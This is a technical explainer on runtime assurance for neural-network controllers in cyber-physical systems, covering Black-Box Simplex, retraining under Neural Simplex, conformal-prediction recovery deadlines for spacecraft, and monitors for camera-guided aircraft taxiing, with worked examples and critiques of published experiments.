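Black-Box Simplex has an unverified backup controller, as the racing car does, but its monitor checks the backup's exact commands before the machine has to depend on them. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, by Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, extends a design their group published in 2022 and tests it on simulated robots and F-16 fighter aircraft. The proof assumes nothing about how either controller works, and it holds even if both are wrong.

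### A complete plan for every command

In each control period, the neural controller proposes one command. The backup makes a plan that starts with this command and continues with the commands it would then give to bring the machine to safety. The monitor simulates the whole plan from the current state and accepts it only if it is permanently safe, meaning that every state along the way is acceptable and the states stay acceptable if the machine repeats the last command forever. For example, a plan could end with a car parked, or with several aircraft flying in circles that don't cross.

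The monitor always stores one plan and replaces it only when it accepts a new one. After each decision, it sends the stored plan's first command to the machine, then deletes that command unless it is the only one left.

The car from the wall example is 20 m from the wall, moving at 10 m/s, and has a control period of half a second. The backup's plan is always to brake at 5 m/s² until the car stops and then hold the brakes.

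| Step | Distance to wall | Speed | Proposed command | Distance the plan needs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 m | 10 m/s | Coast | 15 m | Accepted, car coasts |
| 2 | 15 m | 10 m/s | Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 17.4 m | Rejected, car brakes |
| 3 | 10.6 m | 7.5 m/s | Coast | 9.4 m | Check late, car brakes |
| 4 | 7.5 m | 5 m/s | Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 6.4 m | Accepted, car accelerates |

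In step 1, the plan is to coast for 5 m and then brake for 10 m. After the car coasts, only braking remains in the stored plan. The proposal in step 2 would drive the car into the wall, so the car carries out the first braking command from step 1's plan. Coasting would have been safe in step 3, but the monitor hasn't finished its check when the next command is due, so the car carries out the second braking command. In step 4, the check passes in time, the new plan replaces the rest of the old one, and the neural controller regains control.

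### The theorem and its premises

Let $x_i$ be the state at step $i$, $u_i$ the command and $w_i$ a disturbance within known bounds. The model of the machine is

$$x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i, w_i),$$

and a plan is permanently safe only if every later state is acceptable for every possible series of disturbances.

The safety theorem assumes that the machine starts with a stored plan that is permanently safe from its starting state, and that the monitor accepts only plans that are permanently safe from the current state. Under these premises, the machine stays in acceptable states whatever the two controllers output. The proof is again by induction, with the invariant that the stored plan is permanently safe from the current state. Accepting a new plan preserves the invariant because the new plan is also permanently safe. Carrying out the plan's first command preserves it because the check already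 covered everything that follows, so the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the next state.

Nobody has to verify the backup in advance, because the monitor checks each plan before it is used. An ordinary backup must work from every state in the recoverable set, and Sheikhi and colleagues point out that there is no direct way to construct one for a nonlinear system. In Black-Box Simplex, the backup only has to find one plan from one state at a time. If it finds a bad one, the monitor rejects it and the neural controller loses control for a while. The starting plan is usually easy to supply. Robots at rest can stay at rest, and the F-16s can fly clockwise circles forever. The older requirement for a verified backup is still common, though. For example, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, includes a verified safe controller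 in its Simplex loop.

A monitor that rejected every proposal would also satisfy the safety theorem. Sheikhi and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, giving conditions that keep the neural controller in charge at all times. Each of its commands must leave some way to reach safety, the backup must find a permanently safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor must accept every such plan. Real components do not fully meet these conditions, so experiments are needed to determine how often the neural controller will be in charge.

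### What a slow check costs, and which delays still matter

In the earlier designs, a passed check covered a limited time $T$, and the backup had to act before that time ran out. A stored plan has no such limit. If the check in step 3 and every later check had failed to finish, the car would have braked to a standstill 5 m from the wall and stayed there. A slow check therefore reduces performance without making the car unsafe. The same is true if either controller gets stuck in an infinite loop, provided the monitor stops waiting after a set time.

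Like Selvaraj and colleagues' more permissive check, the monitor uses the proposed command instead of the worst possible one. The coasting car in step 1 therefore needs 15 m instead of 17.4 m.

But the stored commands still have to arrive on time. Looking up the next command takes almost no computing, but a stuck check can block the lookup if both run in the same program, just as a stalled network could delay the rover's safety stop. In step 2, the car could coast for another half second before braking and still stop in time, but a plan that passed with no distance to spare would tolerate no delay.

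The age of the state reading also matters. Suppose a reading puts the car 15.5 m from the wall at 10 m/s, so that coasting passes the monitor's check with half a metre to spare. If the reading is 100 ms old when the command takes effect, a car that has been coasting is really 14.5 m away, and it will hit the wall under the accepted plan. In the theorem's model, the monitor reads the state, checks the plan and sends the command in the same instant. On a real machine these steps take time, so the monitor should start its simulation from the state predicted for the moment the new command takes effect. This prediction can be fairly accurate because the command acting in the meantime is already known.

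Vehicles flying in formation must all follow the same decision. If one aircraft misses the message and continues with the old plan while the others start the new one, the formation flies a combination of plans that the monitor never checked.

### Robots changing places

In the first case study, simulated robots start evenly spaced on a circle with a radius of 10 units and must reach the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. The main controller steers the robots to their targets, and the backup steers them out of the circle. Both use model-predictive control, which chooses commands by optimising a forecast of the next few seconds, so neither is a neural network. Sheikhi and colleagues made both unreliable by cutting the optimisation short. Each command lasts 0.3 s.

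With seven robots, the backup produced a plan at step 11 in which two robots' paths crossed. The monitor rejected it, and the stored plan brought all seven to safety. With 12 robots, the monitor rejected ten proposals, all the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units. Sheikhi and colleagues don't give the total number of proposals, so the rejection rate is unknown.

The run with 12 robots seems to have been lucky. In a later series of runs, each lasting 200 steps, or one minute of simulated time, far fewer robots arrived. The tested remedy, command blending, lets some robots follow the new plan while others follow the stored one.

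| Robots | Share that arrived, all switching together | Share that arrived, with blending |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 42% | 100% |
| 12 | 8% | 99% |
| 13 | 0% | 94% |
| 14 | 0% | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 80% |
| 16 | 0% | 59% |

Sheikhi and colleagues state that they repeated each experiment 20 times, but the averages and standard deviations for 11 and 12 robots without blending fit 12 runs in which either all the robots arrived or none did. On that reading, all the robots arrived in five of the runs with 11 robots and one of the runs with 12.

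Without blending, the monitor rejects the whole group's plan if even one pair is in danger. All the robots then head out of the circle, the main controller brings them back, and the conflict recurs, so they stay safe but never finish. With blending, the monitor replaces one robot's part of the new plan with that robot's part of the stored plan and checks the mixture. If the mixture fails, the monitor replaces another robot's part, and so on. In the worst case it uses the complete stored plan, which it has already checked. Blending needs more checks, but if time runs out the monitor can always fall back on the stored plan.

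The robot monitor's test for permanent safety can miss a future collision. A plan ends with zero acceleration, and the monitor accepts the final state if no two robots' straight paths ahead cross. Sheikhi and colleagues write that such robots will not collide later, but they can if two of them travel in the same direction on parallel lines 1 unit apart, with the faster one behind. The faster robot then passes the slower one at a distance of 1 unit, which counts as a collision. This may never have happened in the experiments, where the backup sends the robots outwards in different directions, but the theorem requires a monitor that never misses such a collision.

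### F-16s crossing a circle

In the second case study, the neural networks are in the backup. The main controller is a conventional autopilot that sends each F-16 straight across a circle, so that all the aircraft would meet in the middle. The backup uses networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers compressed the original table of hundreds of gigabytes into 45 small networks. Each network receives the relative position, heading and speed of two aircraft and recommends a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn.

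There were good reasons not to trust this backup. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions and found starting positions from which the networks let two aircraft collide, even with perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight. An F-16 cannot turn instantly because it has to roll first. Sheikhi and colleagues also used the networks for larger groups, by having each aircraft run them against every other.

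The monitor accepts a plan if every aircraft stays within the limits of the flight model and keeps the required distance, and if the plan ends with every aircraft nearly level and every pair moving apart for several seconds. This last condition avoids the gap in the robots' test, because two aircraft that are moving apart will keep moving apart if both fly straight at constant speed.

A horizontal distance under 500 ft counts as a near mid-air collision. Sheikhi and colleagues set the monitor's limit at 1,500 ft.

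| Aircraft | Closest distance, networks without the monitor | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 7 | 277 ft | no collision |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

Without the monitor, the networks kept four aircraft safe but sent them on much longer detours. The seven aircraft also avoided collisions when the limit was set to 1,000 ft and to 500 ft. Changing the limit meant changing one number in the monitor, whereas changing it in ACAS Xu would have meant recomputing the table and retraining the networks. The group of 15 flew in a pattern resembling a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

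These are only four symmetrical scenarios, with all aircraft at the same height and speed, and Sheikhi and colleagues don't report how many plans the monitor rejected. The results are good evidence that an unsafe autopilot and an unsafe backup can complete a crossing together, but they give little idea of how often the backup would fail in ordinary traffic.

The larger doubt is whether the checks can finish in time. The monitor has to decide every 2 s, and on a laptop the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If one processor core simulates 15 aircraft in turn, it can cover only about 7 s of flight in those 2 s. A 90° turn at the networks' strongest rate takes 30 s, so most checks would probably be late and the aircraft would keep flying their starting circles. With one core per aircraft, 2 s would be enough to simulate 110 s of flight, not counting the time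 to run the networks. Sheikhi and colleagues don't report a run with a real-time deadline, and they warn that the design doesn't suit a system whose checks often time out. Jäger and colleagues give the computation needed for reachability checks during operation as one reason to use ordinary Simplex when computing power and time are limited. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) also verifies during operation, but it checks a certificate, a function meant to prove safety, over a limited look-ahead.

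### When the machine departs from the plan

Both case studies were run entirely in simulation, and the F-16s moved exactly as the monitor's model predicted, which real aircraft would not do. A stored plan is a fixed list of commands, so it doesn't correct for anything that happens after the check. A steady wind that moves all the aircraft equally leaves the distances between them unchanged, but turbulence may affect only one. If it leaves that aircraft 10 ft/s slower than planned for a minute, the aircraft ends up 600 ft out of position. That error could be tolerable if the plan keeps the aircraft 1,500 ft apart, but might not be at 500 ft. A late command has a similar effect. At the F-16s' speed of 807 ft/s, an aircraft that starts a 30° turn one second late ends up about 420 ft from its planned position.

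The next check starts from the new positions and may find a new plan. If it doesn't, the aircraft continue with the stored plan, which the theorem no longer covers. The published algorithm doesn't check the stored plan again, so the monitor would not detect the problem.

If designers include disturbances in the model, the monitor computes reachable sets instead of a single simulation. For seven robots, this took about 1.5 ms with sensor errors and 2 ms with disturbances, far less than the 300 ms control period. However, the calculation with disturbances covered only 12 steps, too few to show that a plan is permanently safe. The disturbance could change each component of a robot's velocity by up to 0.02 per step. After 100 steps, or 30 s, this could halt a robot travelling at its top speed of 2, and further steps could send it back towards the others. Ending the plan with the robots parked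 and their brakes on would avoid this problem.

An unstable machine leaves far less time. On the half-metre pendulum, an error in $z$ grows about 84-fold in one second if the commands don't respond to it. A plan based on a reading that is wrong by 0.1° would be wrong by more than 8° a second later. The F-16s avoid this because trusted low-level controllers use fresh measurements throughout to hold speed and height and carry out the turns. Those controllers are among the things the designers still have to get right in advance.

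## Controllers that keep learning: when to hand control back and how long to wait

In the designs described so far, a neural network that lost control later got it back unchanged, so it could repeat the same mistake. Early Simplex systems avoided this by disabling a rejected controller until a person re-enabled it. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) instead retrains the network while the backup is in charge, then hands control back to the network.

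Learning also complicates the decision to switch. A controller that adapts to a broken part may have to steer badly for a while to identify what broke, and a monitor that intervenes at once would stop it from recovering.

### Testing one step ahead

Phan and colleagues call a command unrecoverable if it would take the machine out of the recoverable set $R$ within one time step. If $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows when command $a$ acts in state $s$, the monitor must switch to the backup whenever

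$$f(s,a) \notin R.$$

The monitor can simulate the step or compute its reachable set. A cruder method ignores the proposed command and switches whenever some command could take the state out of $R$ in one step.

Their main example is a simulated rover with 32 distance sensors, a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes that slow it by 1.6 m/s². The backup brakes fully, and the rover must stop at least 20 cm from any obstacle. A further centimetre covers parts of obstacles that stick out between two sensors' lines of sight. At speed $v$, a state is therefore recoverable if the shortest sensor reading is at least

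$$0.21 + \frac{v^2}{3.2}$$

metres, which comes to 41 cm at top speed. A rover 45 cm from an obstacle can still stop in time, but if the network proposes to continue at top speed for another 0.1 s time step, the rover would end up 37 cm away. The monitor rejects the command and the backup brakes.

Looking one step ahead is enough because the monitor tests each command before the rover carries it out, and the simulated backup acts without delay. In the worst case, the last accepted command leaves the rover exactly 41 cm from the obstacle at top speed. Any delay in braking then uses up the extra centimetre, then the 20 cm clearance, and the rover would touch the obstacle if the brakes were about a quarter of a second late. On a real rover, the look-ahead would have to include the delay, as it did for the braking car.

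### When to hand control back

Control should return to the network only when the backup is unlikely to have to take over again immediately. For the rover, Phan and colleagues require enough room for the longest braking distance plus five steps at top speed. With their numbers, the shortest distance reading must be at least 81 cm. Until then, the backup stops the rover, picks a safe direction at random and drives on cautiously.

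(Their general formula for this kind of condition measures the distance to the farthest state in which the monitor would switch. It should use the nearest, but the rover's own rule is correct.)

In Phan and colleagues' other examples, the monitor simulates the retrained network for ten steps and returns control if it would not have to reject any of the network's commands. This is less cautious than SOTER's return condition, which accounts for every possible command, and Phan and colleagues consider that an advantage. The check works only if the simulated network is the one that takes over, so they stop changing its parameters when it regains control.

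Safety doesn't depend on the return condition as long as the network's first command would pass the one-step test. After that, the monitor tests every command as before.

### Learning from rejected commands

While the backup drives, the network keeps proposing commands, but the rover doesn't carry them out. At each step, a simulator computes where the network's command would have taken the rover. An unrecoverable command receives a large penalty, and any other command is scored on how well it serves the task. The retraining program adds these results to the original training examples and updates the network.

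Training a network on the backup's good commands can be less effective than penalizing its bad ones. Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. In one version of the training, the backup's command replaced each unrecoverable one, both in the simulation and in the training data. The resulting networks proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average. Networks trained with penalties completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps without proposing one. Training that never applies the penalty for a bad command does little to discourage it.

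For the rover, Phan and colleagues first trained a network for 5 million steps, then ran it with the monitor and backup from 10,000 random starting positions. The monitor switched to the backup in 456 of these runs, and the backup drove for 70,974 steps in total, or about 16 s per affected run. Each step updated the network once. They then tested each version of the network alone on the same 1,000 starting positions, ending a run as soon as the monitor would have switched.

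| Training | Unrecoverable command | Out of time | Reached target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 updates in operation | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 updates in operation | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 updates in operation | 8 | 22 | 970 |
| 3 million more steps of original training | 78 | 43 | 879 |

Retraining in operation worked much better than extending the original training, probably because it concentrated on situations near the limit, where the network had been failing. The improvement wasn't steady, since the average score was slightly worse after 20,000 updates than before. The 12 obstacles stayed in the same places, so the test doesn't show how well the improvement would transfer to another course.

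Even the best version proposed an unrecoverable command in 8 of 1,000 runs. Retraining reduces the number of interventions, but the safety proof doesn't rely on it. The reduction would be even less reliable if the simulator that scores the rejected commands were inaccurate.

### The artificial pancreas

Phan and colleagues also applied the design to an artificial pancreas, which reacts over minutes or hours. It measures the blood glucose of a person with type 1 diabetes and controls an insulin pump. Glucose should stay between 4 and 11 mmol/L. Too much insulin pushes it below 4, which is dangerous. The controller cannot remove insulin once the pump has delivered it, so the most the backup can do is turn off the pump.

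Their simulated patient follows three equations:

$$\dot x = -k_a x + u, \qquad \dot I = -k_e I + \frac{k_a}{V_I}x, \qquad \dot G = -p_1 G - p_2 I + p_3.$$

The pump delivers insulin under the skin at rate $u$, and $x$ is the amount of insulin there. The insulin then passes into the blood, where its concentration is $I$, and lowers $G$, the difference between the patient's glucose and a target of 7.8 mmol/L. The other symbols are constants that vary from patient to patient. If 2% of the insulin under the skin enters the blood each minute, half of any dose is still under the skin after 35 minutes.

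A patient whose glucose is 8 mmol/L can therefore be well inside the safe set even though turning the pump off would no longer keep glucose from falling below 4 mmol/L. To test whether a state is recoverable, the monitor simulates the patient with the pump off until glucose stops falling. The state passes if the lowest simulated value is at least 4 mmol/L.

Slow dynamics make the latency budget much longer. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by at most 2 mmol/L, and a faulty network runs the pump at 6 units an hour. Each minute of delay then lowers the eventual minimum by at most 0.2 mmol/L. If the forecast minimum with the pump off is 4.5 mmol/L, the monitor has at least two and a half minutes to act, compared with 39 ms for the half-metre pendulum. The 25 ms that the racing car's monitor took for a check would hardly matter. But a glucose sensor that reports every five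 minutes could delay a reading by twice the budget.

The extra time is available only if the forecast is right. Phan and colleagues assume that the monitor can observe all three quantities, including the insulin under the skin, which a real device would have to estimate. They deliberately undertrained the network, and explain that a real controller may perform just as badly if the constants used in training don't match the patient. But the monitor's forecast would use the same constants, so an error that makes the network overdose could also make the monitor predict too high a minimum and turn off the pump too late.

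This backup also cannot stay in control indefinitely. With the pump off, glucose eventually rises, possibly above 11 mmol/L. The recoverability test covers only the lower limit, so handing control back is part of keeping the patient safe here.

Phan and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs. The monitor switched to the backup in 250 of the first 400 and in none after that. On a separate set of 1,000 starting states, the original network always reached an unrecoverable state and the retrained one never did. Retraining raised the average score from 824 to 2,402. They report 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 runs in which the backup took over, since every step under the backup should produce an update. The amount of retraining behind the improvement is therefore unclear.

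### A fixed time with the backup

A monitor can leave the backup in control for a set time instead of testing whether the network is ready. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) does this with a network that keeps learning on the real machine. Its monitor uses the same kind of ellipsoid as the Furuta pendulum's but switches to the backup before the state reaches the edge. The backup then keeps control for a fixed number of steps, chosen to bring the machine close to the centre. As usual, both controllers run in parallel to avoid a delay at the switch.

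Cao and colleagues also replace the network's unsafe commands in its training data with commands derived from the backup's. This resembles the method that failed in Phan and colleagues' pendulum test, but their system adds the network's command to that of a fixed, model-based controller and corrects only the network's part. They tested it on a cart-pole and a real four-legged robot. *Real-DRL* (2025) describes a similar combination of a learning controller, a safety-focused teacher and a trigger, also tested on a real four-legged robot.

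A fixed wait makes sense only if the backup is guaranteed to finish recovery in that time. For linear systems that switch among several modes, *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) proves that its backup controllers do so within a set number of sampling periods from anywhere in a known region. The proof requires knowing the system's equations in advance, and they aren't available when the neural controller itself has to recover from a fault it hasn't yet identified.

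### Why an immediate switch can prevent recovery

If a fault reverses one of a spacecraft's actuators, a command to turn left turns it right. A controller that doesn't account for the reversal will respond to the growing error by pushing harder the wrong way. An adaptive controller can learn that the direction is reversed by comparing its commands with the spacecraft's response, but it has to issue some commands first, and during those seconds it looks much like a failing controller.

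In *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, Shojaei (2026) built a controller of this kind and tested it in Basilisk, a spacecraft simulator. The controller recovered from 97.8% of reversed actuators and 94.4% of faults that changed an actuator's strength. Neither a conventional controller that ignored faults nor a network trained from scratch by reinforcement learning recovered from any. The best conventional adaptive controller recovered from 55% of the strength faults.

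The adaptive controller runs under a monitor, which Shojaei calls a shield, that can put the spacecraft into a safe hold. The hold is latched, so the controller doesn't regain control when the alarm clears. Shojaei found that this could suppress even a capable controller, because the shield stepped in before the controller had finished adapting. Shojaei therefore gave the controller a deadline for recovery, calculated by split conformal prediction, and took the adaptation into account when deciding whether to engage the shield. The controller then stayed 94.5% autonomous, and the shield still caught cases in which the controller didn't recover.

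### A deadline from past recoveries

Split conformal prediction uses past results to set a limit that a new result will stay within with a chosen probability. "Split" means the results used to set the limit are separate from the data used to train the controller.

For example, an engineer lets a trained controller recover from nine simulated faults it has never met and records the times in seconds:

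12, 15, 16, 19, 21, 24, 28, 35, 60.

If a tenth fault comes from the same source as the other nine, its recovery time is equally likely to rank anywhere from fastest to slowest among the ten. It has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the fastest eight, in which case it is no longer than 35 s. A deadline of 35 s therefore covers a new recovery with a probability of at least 80%.

In general, with $n$ recorded times and an accepted error rate of $\alpha$, the deadline is the $k$-th shortest time, where

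$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the standard proof, which is the argument about places in the order. It doesn't need a model of the spacecraft or any assumption about how recovery times are distributed.

In the example, the deadline for 90% is the ninth time, 60 s. For 95%, the formula selects the tenth time, but there are only nine, so there is no finite deadline. The engineer would need at least 19 runs for 95% and at least 999 for 99.9%.

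A run in which the controller never recovers counts as infinitely long, which also limits the probability a finite deadline can offer. If the controller recovers from 944 of 1,000 test faults, the 95% deadline would be the 951st shortest time, which is infinite. The engineer could calculate the deadline from the successful runs alone, but it would then cover only 95% of the faults from which the controller eventually recovers. The monitor would cut short the other 5% of recoveries, and it would still stop waiting for a controller that never recovers, as it would with any finite deadline.

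### What the probability covers

The 80% in the example is an average over everything that could have happened, including which nine faults the engineer simulated, so the deadline from one particular set of nine may cover more or less than 80%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the distribution of this true coverage for independent samples. For nine runs and a nominal 80%, its standard deviation is about 12 percentage points, and the true coverage has a 7% chance of being below 60%. With 999 runs, the standard deviation falls to 1.3 points. As *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) points out, the distribution depends only on the error rate and the number of runs, so engineers can choose how many to run before they start.

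The guarantee also averages over different kinds of fault. If 90% of faults are easy and the controller meets the deadline for all of them, it can miss the deadline for half of the hard ones and still satisfy a 95% guarantee. A separate deadline for each kind would fix this, but the controller may not yet have identified the kind of fault when the countdown starts.

The proven guarantee is probabilistic, and it requires the recorded cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information about their recovery times. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) stresses that coverage depends on this condition, not on whether the predictive model is correct. A fault of a kind that nobody simulated violates the exchangeability condition.

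In Shojaei's tests, a retrained version of the controller scored only 57% to 67% on faults outside the range used in training. A deadline calibrated on the original range could not cover 95% of such faults, because the controller wouldn't recover from that many. Quadrupling the data from inside the range made performance worse, and Shojaei concludes that a wider variety of training faults matters more than a larger number. More calibration runs from the original range wouldn't help either, because they would only give a more precise estimate of recovery times for faults inside that range.

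*Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) offers a weaker guarantee for data that are not exchangeable: coverage of at least $1-\alpha-\eta$. This guarantee is useful only if someone can bound the extra loss $\eta$, which is difficult for a fault that nobody foresaw.

Retraining a controller's network, as Phan and colleagues do, causes a similar problem because the recorded times came from the old network. Engineers then need new test runs to set the deadline. The recorded times still apply if the controller adapts only by updating its estimate of the fault.

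### The hard limit

Even a perfectly calibrated deadline doesn't limit what the spacecraft does while the controller is learning. Suppose a telescope that must not point at the Sun is 20° from the forbidden direction and turning towards it at 0.5° per second. The faulty actuator can speed up the turn by 0.05° per second each second, and separate backup thrusters can slow it at the same rate. By the braking formula for the car, the backup must act within about 11 s in the worst case. The 80% deadline from the nine test runs would allow 35 s.

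The monitor therefore also needs a hard limit, a trigger threshold set by the latency budget. It switches to the backup when the telescope reaches that threshold or when the deadline expires without the controller recovering, whichever comes first. Because the safety claim depends on the hard limit, a poorly calibrated deadline makes the monitor switch too early or wait for a controller that won't recover, but doesn't let the telescope past the limit.

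*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) calculates a limit of this kind as a time, the latest moment at which a switch to the backup is still certified to work. The method schedules the switch before that moment, leaves the untrusted behaviour untouched until the switch, and needs an accurate model only for the backup.

The formal part of the argument for Shojaei's design covers the shield, which enforces nine rules written in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about what must always or eventually happen. Kind 2, a program that checks such statements against a mathematical model, verified that the shield's predictor is sound. The recovery rates and the 94.5% autonomy figure come from tests, and the deadline rests on a coverage probability.

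A fault can make the usual premises of the shield's proof false. The conventional controller in Shojaei's comparison recovered from none of the faults, so a safe hold that used the same damaged actuator with a similar fixed rule might not hold the spacecraft. The hard limit depends on a backup that still works after the fault, either because it uses separate hardware or because engineers have proved that it can handle the damage.

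## An aircraft taxiing by camera: when the monitor may not see the error

The spacecraft's hard limit works only if the monitor has correct data on where the telescope is pointing. When an aircraft taxis by camera, the monitor may not have correct data on the aircraft's position, because the neural network estimates that position from the camera images. If the estimate is wrong and the monitor relies on it, the monitor can fail to intervene when it should.

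### A network that estimates position

Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, studied this problem with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. According to Collins Aerospace, the demonstration used Deep Taxi, a Boeing platform for autonomous taxiing. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the design, in which the network estimates the position of the runway or taxiway centreline from camera images and the aircraft steers by that estimate.

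*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes Boeing's TaxiNet, which works the same way. It estimates the cross-track error (the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's heading and the centreline). A separate controller converts these two estimates into steering. These networks are much larger than the pendulum's. A comparable one in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) has about 100 layers and more than two million parameters.

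Let $y$ be the aircraft's true distance to the right of the centreline and $\hat y$ the network's estimate. Suppose that as the sun gets lower, the estimate gradually drifts left, until $\hat y = y - 6$ metres. The controller keeps steering slightly right to hold $\hat y$ near zero, and the aircraft ends up 6 m right of the line. A monitor that relies on $\hat y$ detects no error, because $\hat y$ stays near zero throughout. The proof for the braking car doesn't apply here because it assumed that the state estimate was correct.

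### The monitors and the rule for choosing among them

The Collins design therefore has three monitors that estimate the cross-track error without the network, using conventional algorithms that engineers can verify. A monitor selector continually picks the estimate with the highest confidence.

| Monitor | How it estimates the cross-track error | When the selector uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up velocities measured by GPS | Normally |
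| Computer vision | Finds the centreline by edge and pattern detection | GPS is unavailable, or its error is larger than the vision monitor's |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | GPS and vision are both unavailable |

Adding up measurements also adds up their errors. A constant velocity error of 0.05 m/s makes the GPS monitor's position wrong by 3 m after a minute, so the vision monitor's estimate resets it. The inertial monitor starts from the best GPS or vision estimate, and its error grows faster. If its acceleration reading is wrong by 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, its position is wrong by 0.5 m after 10 s and 4.5 m after 30 s.

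A fourth monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data, so that the network can recover from a temporary intervention. If it wrongly accepts an unfamiliar image, the aircraft may resume too soon, but the position monitors can stop it again.

### Slowing down before stopping

A contingency manager uses the selected estimate to issue one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. It considers the aircraft's current position and where the aircraft would stop. Halting is the backup, but a stationary aircraft can block a runway, so Cofer lists both staying on the pavement and avoiding unnecessary stops as requirements.

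The slow command helps with both. Suppose the aircraft leaves the pavement when it is 5 m from the centreline, the selected estimate may be wrong by 1 m, and the heading may be off by up to 10°. At 5 m/s, with a total delay of half a second and brakes that manage 2 m/s², the aircraft can move another 1.52 m sideways before it stops, so the halt must start when the estimated offset reaches 2.48 m. At 2 m/s, the aircraft moves only 0.35 m sideways, and the halt can start as late as 3.65 m. Cofer points out that slowing also allows time for the network to improve its estimate and for the monitors' uncertainty to shrink.

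The uncertainty may grow instead. If only the inertial monitor is working, with the acceleration error above and a starting error of 1 m, an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s must halt after about 22 s even if it appears perfectly centred. If it taxied at 2 m/s from the start, it would have about 27 s.

### What the formal checks establish

The Collins team described the design in AADL, a language for modelling a system's components and their connections. A tool called AGREE then verified contracts, which state what each component guarantees if its inputs satisfy certain assumptions. AGREE checks that the components' guarantees together imply the guarantee for the whole system. Another tool, Resolute, ties the safety argument to the same model. The team generated the monitor selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that each is correct.

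These methods can rule out a selector that picks the wrong monitor or a manager that fails to order a halt. The proof still has to assume that the GPS estimate is within a metre of the true value, because that depends on receivers, buildings and paint.

Cofer also asks whether engineers can define monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. Stopping is a simple backup, but a vision algorithm that must find a painted line in any light is harder to verify, even without a neural network.

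### Tests at the wrong time of day

The Collins team deliberately trained networks badly to simulate unexpected behaviour. They trained one only on morning images and tested its taxiing at 16:00, and trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon. Cofer reports that the monitor intervened and maintained safety in both cases. In the noon test, the slow and halt commands were responses to the predicted cross-track error.

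Cofer also shows the morning-trained network without the monitor, but doesn't do the same for the afternoon-trained one. He doesn't state how far either aircraft strayed from the centreline or how many runs the team made. The demonstrations are evidence that separate position estimates can catch an error caused by unfamiliar light, but they don't test a fault that affects the monitors too.

Other studies give distances for similar networks. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet was to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. In tests that started up to 8 m off the line, the aircraft had 10 s to get within 1.5 m and had to stay there. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, reports simulations of a taxiing network from many starting positions and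 headings. Almost no runs stayed within 30 ft (9 m) of the centreline, about half stayed within 40 ft (12 m), and all stayed within 50 ft (15 m). Some of that distance came from the starting positions. But runs that began left of the line succeeded much more often than those that began right of it, which suggests a weakness in the training data, the camera placement or the controller.

Boeing has also demonstrated experimental automated taxiing on a real Cessna Caravan in a project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), as Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*.

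### Late, missed and false alarms

A monitor with a proven reaction time of 50 ms gives no protection against an error that its inputs don't reveal. The proof may be correct, but the reaction time is counted from an event that the monitor never detects. This is a serious objection to any safety case that bounds only the delay.

A detection is late if the alarm comes after the latency budget has run out. Designers can fix this with an earlier trigger threshold, a faster sensor or a lower speed. These remedies don't help with a missed detection, where no alarm comes. In the example of the setting sun, $\hat y$ stays near zero, so lowering the threshold from 2.48 m to 1 m would change nothing. A false alarm stops an aircraft that was in no danger. Making a detector more sensitive reduces missed detections but usually causes more false alarms. Designers often respond by requiring the suspicious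 reading to persist, which delays detection.

Suppose a detector examines ten camera frames a second. It wrongly flags 1% of good frames and correctly flags 90% of bad ones, and the monitor raises an alarm after $k$ flagged frames in a row. If the frames are independent and each is flagged with probability $p$, the average number of frames until the alarm is

$$\frac{1-p^k}{p^k(1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.01$ this gives the time between false alarms, and with $p = 0.9$ the time to detect a real error.

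| Flagged frames required in a row | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect an error | Errors still undetected after 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 s | 0.11 s | almost none |
| 2 | 17 minutes | 0.23 s | 0.006% |
| 3 | 28 hours | 0.37 s | 0.5% |
| 5 | 32 years | 0.69 s | 11% |

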